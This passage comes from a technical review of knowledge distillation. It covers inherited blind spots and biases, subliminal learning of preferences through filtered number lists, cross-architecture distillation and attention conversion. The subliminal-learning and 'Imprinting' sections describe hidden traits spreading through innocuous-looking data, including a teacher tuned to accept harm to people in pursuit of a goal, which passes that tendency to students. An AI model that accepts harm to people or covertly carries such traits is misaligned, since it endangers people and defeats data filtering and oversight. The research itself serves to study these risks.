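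The results from the picture networks support the second outcome, because these networks matched their teachers' outputs across the whole picture and still forgot more. But their teachers came from an unusual evolutionary process, and a picture is a very small domain. For language models, the most direct test would be to fine-tune Han's output-restored Qwen model and the original on the same new tasks. The restored model predicts text almost as well as the original, even though its CKA is only 0.894, so a large gap after fine-tuning would show that the two models differed in what they could learn despite their similar outputs.

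## What students inherit beyond the right answers

Students can inherit more than their teachers' errors, though shared errors are the most visible. In some experiments, students trained on outputs acquired properties that their training data never displayed, such as a teacher's invariance to colour or its preference for owls. In Yang and Park's experiments, however, students closely matched their teachers' outputs without acquiring the teachers' maps.

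### Blind spots and invariances

The first broad tests used image classifiers. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) trained students with soft targets, FitNets-style hints or contrastive distillation, in each case together with the correct labels. They compared these students with independent students trained only on the labels.

One study used Grad-CAM to map the regions that supported the correct class in 5,000 ImageNet test images. It measured how often the teacher's map was more similar to the distilled student's than to an independent student's, which would happen half the time by chance. Soft targets and contrastive distillation raised the figure clearly above 50%, and hints raised it a little. The soft-target students had received only probabilities and labels, so the probabilities must contain some information about which regions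 the teacher uses.

The next test used adversarial images, which contain tiny changes calculated from a network's gradients to make the network misclassify them. Ojha and colleagues altered images in this way for the teacher, kept the ones it misclassified, and tested the students on them. The table gives the percentage that each student also misclassified.

| Teacher and student | Independent | Soft targets | Hints | Contrastive |
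|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 to ResNet18 | 44.2 | 52.0 | 48.3 | 50.5 |
| VGG19 to VGG11 | 62.3 | 69.7 | 79.8 | 70.5 |
| VGG19 to ResNet18 | 36.2 | 43.0 | 47.7 | 49.0 |
| VGG19 to VGG11, images made to fool another network | 69.0 | 70.5 | 70.7 | 70.6 |

The last row is a control. Images designed to fool an unrelated network fooled all the students about equally often, so the students had acquired some of their own teacher's weaknesses rather than just becoming more fragile overall. This happened even in settings where distillation didn't improve accuracy, so a student's accuracy can be a poor guide to how much it has inherited from its teacher.

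Ojha and colleagues also trained a teacher on pictures with randomly altered brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, while its students saw only ordinary pictures. They measured how often each network gave the same label to a picture and its recoloured version. The teacher did so 92.5% of the time and an independent student 71.3%. Soft targets raised the student's figure to 82.1%, contrastive distillation to 79.4% and hints to only 72.2%. With a teacher that had never seen recoloured pictures, soft targets gave 74.0%, so most of the improvement came from the first teacher's training on them. Artificial soft labels made without a teacher also helped only slightly, which is hard to explain if soft targets are just a regulariser.

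The weak result for hints may be due more to the choice of layer than to the kind of signal. When Ojha and colleagues moved the hint to later layers, colour invariance rose. In a test with handwritten digits, the teacher had learned from grey digits, coloured digits and digits pasted onto photographs, while the students trained only on the grey ones. Hints did best on coloured digits, scoring 97.1%, compared with 91.8% for soft targets, 84.0% for contrastive distillation and 72.9% for an independent student. On the photographic backgrounds, soft targets did best, with 67.9% against 56.1% for the independent student.

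Some properties transferred substantially only when the student lost accuracy. One teacher, trained on pictures repainted in random styles, relied on shape rather than texture in 81% of the cases where the two conflicted, compared with 21% for a student trained independently. A student trained with a heavy weight on soft targets relied on shape in 50% of these cases, but its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 70.0% to 61.5%. With a light weight, accuracy rose slightly, but the student relied on shape in only 26% of cases.

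Biases can pass from teacher to student in the same way. In one test on classifying faces by gender, the teacher had seen no faces from one racial group. The student trained on a mixture of faces, and a network trained on the same mixture without distillation was about equally accurate across groups. Distillation raised the student's overall accuracy, but the gain was smaller for the group missing from the teacher's data.

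### Why outputs constrain so much

Ojha and colleagues explain these results with a linear classifier. Suppose a teacher scores each point by

$$z = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + 1$$

and assigns it to one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. At the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the scores are 1, 3 and −2. The labels give only the signs, and infinitely many lines separate the points correctly. A student that must reproduce the scores has three equations for three unknowns, and their only solution is the teacher's own weights. It will then agree with the teacher everywhere, including on kinds of input it has never seen. In general, a linear classifier with $m$ inputs needs $m+1$ points that don't lie in a common hyperplane.

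A deep network has far more weights than this, and many different networks can give the same scores on the training data. The argument therefore explains why scores constrain a student more than labels do, but it doesn't prove that scores determine the student. Measurements on the digit classifiers suggest a partial effect. The overlap between the students' and the teacher's decision regions for coloured digits was 0.42 without distillation, 0.67 with soft targets and 0.80 with hints.

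The students' hidden features also became more similar to the teacher's. With a ResNet50 teacher and a ResNet18 student, soft targets raised the CKA between corresponding layers more than hints from a middle layer did. Ojha and colleagues calculated these scores from only 100 images.

### Shortcuts the data can't rule out

Wu, Lubana and colleagues, in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, asked whether a student reaches its answers the same way as its teacher. They call an input attribute a mechanism if a model's prediction depends on it. For example, if changing the background of a picture changes the predicted label, the background is a mechanism for that model.

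To control the attributes, they built pictures with up to three clues to the class: a CIFAR-10 photograph, a clothing picture from another dataset, and a box of random pixels whose position indicated the class. They trained teachers and students on every combination of clues. All the networks were ResNet-18s, and the students learned from soft targets without labels.

When the box was informative in both datasets, students learned to use it with nearly 100% accuracy and neglected the photograph. They may not have inherited this shortcut from the teacher, since neural networks tend to prefer simple clues anyway. A student that learned a clue its teacher had never used is more revealing. If the clothing picture always agreed with the box in the student's data, the labels from a teacher that relied on the box were also correct for the clothing, so the student could learn from either. A student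 that learned from the clothing matched the teacher's outputs on the training data while using a different clue.

Wu and colleagues tested two signals that might prevent this. Matching input gradients as well as outputs made students slightly more likely to learn the teacher's clues and slightly less likely to learn clues found only in their own data, but the students matched the teacher's outputs less closely when the two datasets differed. Contrastive distillation suppressed the box much more strongly and gave the lowest KL divergence from the teacher, but it lowered accuracy by around 40%. It also suppressed shortcuts that the teacher itself used, so it wasn't simply passing on the teacher's mechanisms. All the students stopped training after a fixed number of passes, and contrastive training was the slowest, so longer training might have recovered some of the accuracy.

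A second experiment shows the limit more clearly. The input was a string of bits, and a hard rule determined the label. The teacher had learned the hard rule, but the student's data also contained an easy clue. Students still learned the hard rule unless the clue was correct in every example, though they learned it more slowly as the clue became more common. When the clue was always correct, following it gave the same outputs as the hard rule on all the training data, so matching outputs could not distinguish the two. Matching gradients sped up learning as long as some examples separated the clue from the hard rule.

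### Features and circuits in output-trained students

In *What Do Students Learn?*, Kang and Kim (2026) looked for the same effects inside the network. They trained ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-100 using soft targets from ResNet-152 teachers. They reduced the last hidden layer of each network to its 50 main directions of variation, then grouped directions that behaved alike across networks, so that one "feature" could appear in several of them. They compared 20 students, 20 teachers and 20 baseline networks, which had the students' architecture but no teacher.

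The students had 170 features in common with the teachers and 132 with the baselines, although they shared an architecture only with the baselines. The baselines and teachers had 96 in common. The baselines also had many features that were active on only a few pictures, and the students had fewer of these. The average picture activated about 71 features in the baselines, 60 in the students and 59 in the teachers.

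Kang and Kim conclude that soft targets act as a regulariser on features, leading each student to rely on a smaller, more reusable set. The averages don't quite show this, because a feature counts if any of the 20 networks in a group uses it. The count would also be lower if the students resembled one another more than the baselines did, even if each student used as many features as a baseline. The overlap with the teachers is better evidence of transfer.

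Some of what soft targets teach may also be available without a teacher, because similarities between classes, such as otter and beaver, come from the dataset rather than from a particular teacher. Kang and Kim found a correlation of 0.85 between the teacher's average probabilities for wrong classes and the mistakes that baseline networks made. They also used a network's own pattern of confusions as soft targets and improved on two earlier self-distillation methods by 1.2%.

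The object-tracking experiment by Wadhwa and colleagues gives a rough measure of how much of a teacher language model's internal mechanism a student learns from its outputs. Training on the teacher's answers alone moved the student's circuit towards the teacher's, but much less than directly supervising the attention heads did.

### A preference hidden in numbers

In all these cases, the student's data concerned the task. Cloud, Le and colleagues removed that connection in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, April 2026; preprint 2025). They gave a language model a preference, such as one for owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. After filtering out anything that referred to the preference, they fine-tuned another copy of the original model on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, that copy named owls more often than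 it had before fine-tuning. They called this effect subliminal learning. The traits in the study were simple ones, such as favourite animals and trees, according to Nature Asia.

The effect can be large. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and a preference for cats. The original model chose cats in 3.1% of its answers. A student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher chose them in 2.9%, and a student trained on numbers from the biased teacher chose them in 91.1%.

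Students often inherit the topic more than the teacher's attitude towards it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used some teachers that loved cats and others that hated them. When asked which animal they loved, students of cat-loving teachers named a cat in 42% of answers and students of cat-hating teachers in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65% of answers if their teacher loved it and 3% if their teacher hated it.

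Amjith and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-8B, which processes both text and images, so they could also check whether training on number lists, without any pictures, had changed how the students represented pictures. In 53 of 56 students, the hidden features of unrelated pictures shifted towards those of pictures showing the teacher's topic. Most shifts were small, and those for animals and colours averaged about 5% of the distance between pictures of the topic and pictures of other things. But when an image generator used the cat students to process its prompts, it drew cats more often.

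### The theorem for a shared starting point

Cloud and colleagues also proved a result that explains how this is possible. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher takes one small gradient step on a loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{trait}}$ that rewards some trait:

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 - \varepsilon g, \qquad g = \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{trait}}(\theta_0).$$

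Now take any input $u$, however unrelated to the trait. Let $h$ be the network's output on it, and let $G$ contain the derivatives of that output with respect to the weights. For a small step, the teacher's output changes by

$$h(u;\theta_T) - h(u;\theta_0) \approx -\varepsilon\, G g.$$

The student tries to match this output by minimising half the squared distance to it. At $\theta_0$, the gradient of that loss is

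$$G^\top\big(h(u;\theta_0) - h(u;\theta_T)\big) \approx \varepsilon\, G^\top G g,$$

so a step of size $\eta$ takes the student to

$$\theta_S = \theta_0 - \eta\varepsilon\, G^\top G g.$$

The effect on the trait loss is the product of its gradient and the student's step:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{trait}}(\theta_S) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{trait}}(\theta_0) \approx -\eta\varepsilon\, g^\top G^\top G g = -\eta\varepsilon\,\lVert Gg\rVert^2 \le 0.$$

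A squared length can't be negative, so to this order of approximation, the student's step never moves it away from the trait. The step moves the student towards the trait unless the teacher's change of weights has no effect on the output for $u$. The input affects only how far the student moves towards the trait.

The argument fails if the student starts from different weights. The student's own derivatives then replace one $G$ and one $g$ in the last expression, and the gap that training is meant to close also includes all the initial differences between the two networks. The expression is no longer a squared length and can have either sign.

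The theorem covers only one small step, while real students take thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the theorem as a local statement. Moving the teacher further from the starting point makes its signal clearer at first, but if the teacher moves too far, the student's later steps are not guaranteed to keep leading towards the trait.

### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small digit classifier, and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) reproduced it with 100 random seeds. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs that correspond to no digit. The teacher learns to classify digits using only the first ten. The student starts from the teacher's initial weights and learns to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random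 noise. Its training includes no digits, labels or teacher outputs for any class, yet it classified 55.3% of real digits correctly on average, with individual runs between 26% and 76%.

Kitkana and Arora then checked whether the theorem's mechanism still operated after the first step. On 78% of steps, the direction that brought the student closer to the teacher's extra outputs also improved its digit classification. The gradients for the two objectives were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but the small advantage accumulated. When they removed the shared component from each update, the student matched the extra outputs just as well as before, but its digit accuracy fell to 10.1%, no better than guessing.

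Further tests by Li and colleagues show which conditions matter. In their version, a student with the teacher's starting weights reached 75.2%, while one with different starting weights reached 9.5%. Transfer disappeared when they froze the layers shared by the digit outputs and extra outputs. Adding more extra outputs helped up to about five or ten, and random noise worked better than real digits. Li and colleagues suggest that noise activates more of the network's features and so reveals more of what the teacher changed.

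### Transfer between different models

Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between independently initialised models, and many later papers treated a shared base model as a requirement. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) revised that view in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used small language models that others had pretrained repeatedly with different starting weights, data orders or collections of text. They trained students on number lists and measured how much this raised the probability of the teacher's favourite animal.

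| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (points) | Largest gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different starting weights | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, different weights and text | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
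| Pythia with OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

The medians leave out every run that failed to beat all the controls, so they overstate the typical effect. For Pythia models with both properties changed, this excludes 81% of the runs. But 5,010 runs beat every control, and chance would rarely produce more than 586, so transfer between different models is real, though usually weak.

Changing only the order of the pretraining data reduced the median from 35.3 to 6.0, although both models had begun pretraining with identical weights. This is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem concerns the weights at the start of distillation, and by then the two models' weights differed.

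Tang and colleagues also found that number frequencies alone carry part of the signal. They counted how often each number came first in the biased teacher's lists, then replaced all the numbers in an ordinary model's lists with random draws at those frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. The artificial lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier work on models tuned to follow instructions had found that similar changes removed most of the effect.

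A second set of experiments used on-policy distillation on ordinary text, where the preference is easier to see. The text mentions no animals, but a teacher with a preference for bears puts bear-related words among its ten most probable tokens over a hundred times as often as the original model does. When Tang and colleagues removed 43 animal names from the loss, transfer dropped sharply, though some remained.

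### How numbers carry a preference

Frequencies describe the data but don't explain why a particular set of numbers should make a model prefer bears. One proposal is token entanglement. As Amjith and colleagues summarise it, raising the probability of "owl" in a model can also raise the probability of "087", and a prompt containing "087" can make the model favour owls. Other work attributes the transfer to divergence tokens, which occur at the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. Masking those positions during training removes most of the effect, which shows where the signal is but is compatible with several accounts of how it arises.

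*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a more mechanical explanation, based on steering vectors, which are fixed vectors that researchers add to a model's hidden features to change its behaviour. On this account, an instruction to love owls has much the same effect on the teacher as adding a steering vector, and the student learns a similar vector from the numbers. Most demonstrations have used tens of thousands of examples, and *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) extends the idea to explain this by treating the student's task as recovering a vector from very noisy measurements. The account doesn't cover the digit classifier. Changing the bias terms is the closest equivalent there to adding a fixed vector, and students that could change only those terms stayed near 10% accuracy.

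It may not cover all language models either. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) compared teachers given a preference by a steering vector with teachers given one by an instruction. Students of the steered teachers developed a change in their hidden features that closely resembled the teacher's vector, at the layer where the researchers had added it. Students of the instructed teachers didn't, although their preferences had changed at least as much. Amjith and colleagues, by contrast, used instructed teachers and found that a constant vector reproduced the shift in picture features and much of the effect on generated images. Both results could hold if instructed teachers pass on a constant change in some other direction, but Hadley and Gultepe also tried to train a steering vector on the numbers from instructed teachers and failed.

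They propose that the link between animals and numbers is mostly accidental, the product of random structure in the weights that teacher and student share. A meaningful link would be one like cats and the number nine, because cats are said to have nine lives. To test this, they added random noise to the weights of both models before the experiment. If transfer depended on learned associations, noise should have weakened it. Instead, transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. The increase could have another cause, because noise might also make a model easier to change by fine-tuning.

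The link between a teacher's preference and the numbers it generates can't be entirely random, because similar preferences leave similar traces in the numbers. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how a teacher's preference changed its student's answers for 30 related traits. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than that of answering "emerald". In 75.3% of their tests, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own, though with 29 competitors, noise alone would often produce that outcome. Stronger evidence is that transfer within groups of similar traits, such as shades of one colour or animals of one kind, exceeded transfer between groups in all 30 experimental settings. Traits that changed the teacher's number probabilities in similar ways also tended to transfer to each other,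 with correlations of 0.28 to 0.72. A measure based on the models' activations predicted transfer better in all 12 settings compared, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.81.

Students can inherit abilities as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen3.6 teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small network with random weights, a skill that no pretraining text could have contained. Students acquired some of this skill from the teacher's probabilities on unrelated word continuations and general answers. In another test, training on unrelated text that the teacher had written raised students' letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%. The best steering vector reached 48.8%, and no instruction matched the students on either skill. For letter counting, at least, the students seem to have acquired more than a single fixed vector can provide.

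### Tendencies in correct answers

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested a form of distillation much closer to ordinary practice than training on random numbers. They made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and one less willing. Both versions answered science and reasoning questions unrelated to safety, and Tang and Yen kept only the questions that both versions, the original model and a control had answered correctly. Students built on other base models were then trained on one version's correct answers.

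The students improved at the task and also took on their teacher's tendency to avoid or accept harm. In scenarios where an assistant had to choose between its objective and human safety, a Qwen2.5-7B student of the harm-avoiding teacher chose safety in 58.7% of cases, and a student of the harm-accepting teacher did so in 31.0%. The teachers chose safety in 56.3% and 24.9% of cases, so the students inherited nearly all of the difference between them, despite being of a different size and generation. Students based on Granite-4.1-8B, a model from another developer, chose safety in 51.5% and 28.1% of cases.

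Tang and Yen then excluded the divergence tokens, about 2% of all positions, from the loss. The table shows the remaining difference between the two students, in percentage points.

| Student | All tokens | Random tokens excluded | Divergence tokens excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 | 27.1 | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 23.5 | 26.1 | 9.5 |

These tokens matter more than others, but they account for only part of the effect. The difference between the students remained when another model rewrote the answers, whereas paraphrasing had removed the signal in earlier work on subliminal learning. This suggests that a worked solution transmits the teacher's tendencies partly through content that other models can also interpret, such as which considerations it includes. On-policy distillation, which uses none of the teacher's own text, also transmitted the tendency, but more weakly, with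 a difference of 7.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.1 for Granite.

The effect was weaker with teachers based on Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, and Granite students of those teachers hardly differed. Tests of whether students refused harmful requests showed no consistent pattern with either family of teachers. Students of the harm-accepting Qwen3 teacher became more cautious after later training on safety preferences, but they remained less cautious than students of the original model after the same training.

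### What teacher and student already share

A student that begins as a copy of the teacher's base model has nearly all of the teacher's features. The two differ only in what the teacher learned afterwards, and the teacher's outputs on almost any input contain some evidence of that change. The student may need very little of this evidence to acquire the same trait. Li and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B to match the cat-preferring teacher's hidden features on a few randomly chosen dimensions out of 3,584. Students that matched two to five dimensions chose cats in 50% to 63% of their answers, compared with about 6% for students that matched one.

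An unrelated student has to build its own features, and the teacher's outputs can guide it only where different features would produce different outputs on the training data. Soft targets on varied photographs could therefore pass on much of a teacher's insensitivity to colour, while the bit-string students couldn't learn a hard rule from examples in which an easy clue always gave the right answer. Outputs convey only part of the teacher's representations to such students, and the training inputs largely determine which part. Yang and Park's students were also unrelated to their teachers, because they came from different random seeds. Their failure to acquire the teachers' maps doesn't show what output matching would do for a student that shared its teacher's starting weights.

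## Which signals survive a change of architecture

A student that shares its teacher's architecture but starts from different random weights has to learn its own features, though it can build them in the same way as the teacher. A student with a different architecture may not be able to. Teacher-student pairs with different architectures therefore help show which signals are general and which are specific to one architecture.

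Mansourian and colleagues write in their survey that a student may struggle to learn from final outputs alone, especially when its architecture differs from the teacher's. In another survey, Fang and colleagues expect relational losses to be more robust in such cases, because these losses are less likely to pass on quirks of the teacher's features.

### Convolutions, transformers and MLPs

Most image classifiers belong to one of three designs. Convolutional networks apply small filters across the picture, which favours local detail. Vision transformers exchange information between distant patches through attention, and MLP models do so through fully connected layers. Hao, Guo and colleagues (2023) used CKA in *One-for-All* to compare the features of one network of each kind. Networks had similar features at similar depths only if they shared a design. The convolutional network's features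 resembled only those in the early layers of the other two.

They then trained students with teachers of a different architecture, using 15 teacher-student pairs on ImageNet and 12 on CIFAR-100. The table counts the pairs in which the student was less accurate than the same network trained without a teacher.

| Training signal | ImageNet, of 15 pairs | CIFAR-100, of 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Soft targets | 0 | 2 |
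| FitNets-style hints | 4 | 5 |
| Correlation congruence | 3 | 3 |
| Distances and angles | 11 | 9 |
| Contrastive | 12 | 6 |
| One-for-All | 0 | 0 |

Outputs were the safest of the older signals, but matching distances and angles usually did harm. Correlation congruence, another relational method, did harm less often, but it usually gained less than one point. These results don't support either survey's expectation.

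Distances and angles also failed to help a ResNet-50 with a ResNet-152 teacher, so the difference in design isn't the only cause. The effect of design is clearer for contrastive distillation. A ResNet-18 scored 69.75% on ImageNet without a teacher and 71.17% with contrastive distillation from a ResNet-34. It scored between 68.40% and 69.25% when the teacher was one of two transformers or an MLP model.

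Hints had the most variable results. Hints from ConvNeXt, a convolutional teacher, reduced a small transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 72.63% to 24.06%, while soft targets from the same teacher raised it to 76.44%. On ImageNet, hints beat soft targets in 7 of the 15 pairs, including all three with a ResNet-50 teacher. One transformer student scored 72.17% by itself, 75.10% with ResNet-50's soft targets and 75.84% with its hints. Hao and colleagues suggest that ResNet-50's small filters capture textures that transformers and MLP models miss when they cut a picture into patches. ConvNeXt also starts by cutting the picture into patches, and its hints left all three of its ImageNet students less accurate than training without a teacher. Features that differ from the student's own may therefore harm it or supply something it lacks, and a low CKA isn't enough to tell which will happen.

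### Comparing features as predictions

During training, the One-for-All method adds four temporary branches to the student at different depths, each with a projector and a classifier. Every branch learns to match the teacher's final output. This trains the student's intermediate layers without using the teacher's intermediate features, so the method's success is further evidence that outputs survive a change of architecture.

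Different designs can also disagree about the wrong classes. A convolutional network may find cars and trucks similar because both have wheels, while a transformer may separate them by overall shape. Hao and colleagues therefore give more weight to the correct class $c$ when the teacher is confident:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OFA}} = -(1+p_c)^{\gamma}\log q_c - \sum_{k\neq c} p_k\log q_k.$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities. Raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 1.4 increases the weight on the correct class by 29% when the teacher gives it a probability of 0.9, but by only 11% when that probability is 0.3.

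A ResNet-18 with a small transformer as its teacher reached 70.22% accuracy with soft targets, 70.62% with the new loss at the last layer, and 71.34% with the four branches added. The full method beat the best alternative by up to 0.7 points on ImageNet and 8.0 on CIFAR-100. Direct hints still helped a transformer student with a ResNet-50 teacher, raising its accuracy from 75.73% to 76.55%.

A more accurate teacher with a different architecture doesn't always produce a more accurate student. The ResNet-18 reached 72.10% with a ResNet-34 that scored 73.31%, but only 71.85% with a transformer that scored 81.38%. A larger student, ResNet-50, did better with a transformer, reaching 81.33% compared with 80.64% from a less accurate ResNet-152. Using the feature method ReviewKD, the same student reached 80.06% with the ResNet-152 but only 79.32% with the transformer, which was lower than its accuracy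 without a teacher.

Features transfer more easily between different families of convolutional networks. *Scale Decoupled Distillation* (Wei, Luo and Luo, 2024) lists six such pairs on CIFAR-100 in which both networks have the same number of stages. ReviewKD, a feature-based method, beat soft targets on all six, by 1.5 to 3.4 points. It could not be used on four other pairs with different numbers of stages, where contrastive distillation and soft targets each did best on two.

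### Replacing attention in a language model

A more controlled test changes one component and keeps the rest. In a transformer, attention compares each token with every earlier one, so its total cost grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention instead summarises the past in a matrix $S_t$ of fixed size:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t^\top v_t, \qquad o_t = q_t S_t,$$

where $q_t$, $k_t$ and $v_t$ are the query, key and value of token $t$. The cost per token stays constant, but the model can no longer look up an earlier token exactly.

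Bick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers to SSMs*, developed a method called MOHAWK for converting a trained transformer into this kind of model. They replaced the attention layers of Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, with a version of Mamba-2, which also keeps a fixed-size summary. Both components can be written as a matrix $M$ that determines how much each token contributes to each later one. In attention, $M$ contains the attention weights. In Mamba-2, the contribution of token $j$ to token $i$ is

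$$M_{ij} = (\alpha_{j+1}\cdots\alpha_i)\,(c_i\cdot b_j),$$

where $c_i$ and $b_j$ act like a query and a key, and each $\alpha$ controls how much the model forgets at that step. If every $\alpha$ is 0.9, a token ten steps back keeps 35% of its original weight.

MOHAWK has three stages:

1. Each new layer learns to match the teacher's mixing matrix by minimising $\lVert M_T(u) - M_S(u)\rVert_F$.
2. Each new block learns to reproduce the attention block's output by minimising $\lVert \text{Attn}(u) - \text{Mixer}(u)\rVert_2$.
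3. The student takes all its other weights from the teacher, and the whole network learns to match the teacher's output probabilities.

In the first two stages, the input $u$ comes from the teacher's preceding layer, so every layer can train separately. The table shows average scores on six language tests after 5 billion tokens of training. In the last column, the student has the teacher's architecture but learns its attention layers from scratch.

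| Stages used | All attention replaced | Four attention layers kept | Same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 53.3 | 58.1 | 63.1 |
| Outputs | 54.5 | 60.4 | 59.9 |
| Hidden states, then outputs | 62.3 | 63.2 | 64.3 |
| All three | 62.7 | 64.0 | 64.9 |

The teacher scored 64.9. Without attention, hidden states and outputs together recovered most of the teacher's performance, but neither was enough alone. Hidden states alone were more useful the closer the student's architecture was to the teacher's. Matching the mixing matrices beforehand added only 0.4 to 0.8 points.

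Feature matching often failed between dissimilar image models, but here a plain distance between hidden states worked as a loss without a projector. The student inherits the teacher's MLPs, embeddings and output layer, which were all trained to use the teacher's coordinates. Those coordinates are therefore not arbitrary for the student, and each new layer has a well-defined function to learn.

The inherited parts also account for much of the result. When Bick and colleagues trained only the Mamba-2 layers and froze everything else, the score fell only from 62.7 to 61.4. Their final model was trained on 3 billion tokens and scored 62.6, compared with 59.6 for a Mamba-2 model trained from scratch on 315 billion. It needed so few tokens partly because its teacher had already been trained on 150 billion.

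The new component must also be able to do what the old one did. With the same training recipe, Mamba-2 students averaged 59.2 on five tests, while students whose mixing matrices took the form of a convolution or simple linear attention averaged 35.0 and 36.4, respectively.

### Attention maps and attention outputs

Later conversions mostly dropped the matrix stage. *RADLADS* (Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues, 2025) copies the attention weights where they fit, trains the new layers to reproduce the attention outputs, and then matches the final probabilities. This method converted Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters with 350 to 700 million tokens, and the largest conversion cost less than $2,000.

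Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copy the Same, Distill the Difference*, compared the possible signals directly in vision transformers with five replacements for standard attention. Copying the teacher's query, key and value weights hardly helped, changing a base-sized student's ImageNet accuracy by between −1.2 and +0.2 points for four of the designs. Copying the MLP weights gave most of the benefit of pre-training, and adding a loss on attention outputs brought students close to or level with the original transformer.

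Matching attention maps worked about as well as matching attention outputs for two designs whose weights, like the teacher's, are positive and sum to 1. It worked less well for a third design, which allows negative weights, and some designs never compute a map. The outputs are easier to transfer because every replacement has to produce them, whether or not it uses a map to calculate them.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taylor-Calibrate*, identify a similar problem in language models. Copied attention weights don't determine how quickly the new layer should forget or when it should write to memory, so much of the student's training goes into correcting a poor initialisation. Their method sets the forgetting and writing parameters from statistics of the teacher's attention, then trains the student to match the teacher's outputs. *Attention to Mamba* (2026) instead distils attention into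 linear attention first, then uses the result to initialise a Mamba-based model.

### What short tests missed

Benchmark scores made these conversions look more complete than they were. One of Goldstein and colleagues' models, QRWKV6-7B, kept 87% of its teacher's above-chance score on the knowledge test MMLU and roughly matched the teacher on common-sense questions. In *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model could find facts hidden in texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The teacher found all of them, while the student found 0.1%.

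Keeping some attention layers helps, but the converted model can still fall well short of its teacher. In *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right*, Chen, Thai and colleagues (2026) keep the quarter of attention layers whose replacement most damages recall relative to common-sense reasoning. When Raje and colleagues tested the resulting 5-billion-parameter model, it found 58.0% of the hidden facts and averaged 6.4% on mathematics, while its teacher scored 99.9% and 58.5%.

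Raje and colleagues attribute such failures to training on stored text. A recurrent student compresses everything it has generated into its summary, so an early mistake affects all its later predictions. They first match hidden states and then outputs, as before, and finish with on-policy distillation on 2 billion tokens of text the student generates. The passages start at 512 tokens and double in length each time progress stalls, up to 32,000.

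A Qwen3-4B student that kept a quarter of the attention layers found all the hidden facts and averaged 67.6% on mathematics, against 81.1% for its teacher. A MiMo-7B student averaged 72.2%, against 77.3% for its teacher. Training on synthetic retrieval tasks partly explains the students' perfect retrieval. On common-sense tasks, they kept 87% and 94% of their teachers' scores.

A comparison with other kinds of text shows the value of the last stage more directly. All three Qwen3-4B students in this table started from the same partly trained model and then trained on the teacher's probabilities for another 400 million tokens.

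| Source of the text | MATH-500 | AIME'24 | AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 87.0% | 33.3% | 31.7% |
| Stored dataset | 78.1% | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Teacher | 80.0% | 17.5% | 16.7% |

Training on the student's own text nearly doubled the scores on the two harder tests. The on-policy loss also reverses the KL divergence, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, the teacher's outputs evidently transferred much more knowledge across the change of architecture when they covered the situations that arise in the student's own text.

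*On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to choosing which attention layers to keep. An earlier method gave every layer the teacher's hidden states, so it could not detect errors that build up from one replaced layer to the next. Lan and colleagues instead run complete candidate models on their own hidden states and score them by how well they match the teacher's outputs. This raised scores on RULER, a set of long-text tests, by an average of 2.42 points.

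Fidelity is still limited when the student has no attention. *DreamingGoose* (2026) reports that, even on the text used for distillation, fully recurrent students of Qwen3 chose the same next token as their teachers only 74.6% of the time with 1.7 billion parameters and 77.9% with 8 billion. Han's repaired models, which had the same architecture as their teacher, reached 99%.

### Recognition features in image generators

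Features can also help when teacher and student perform different tasks. A diffusion model generates pictures by learning to remove noise from them. Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Alignment for Generation*, trained diffusion transformers to match the features of a recognition model such as DINOv2. The method, REPA, gives the student a noisy picture and the teacher the clean original. If $t_n$ and $s_n$ are their features for patch $n$ and $r$ is a small projector, the extra loss is

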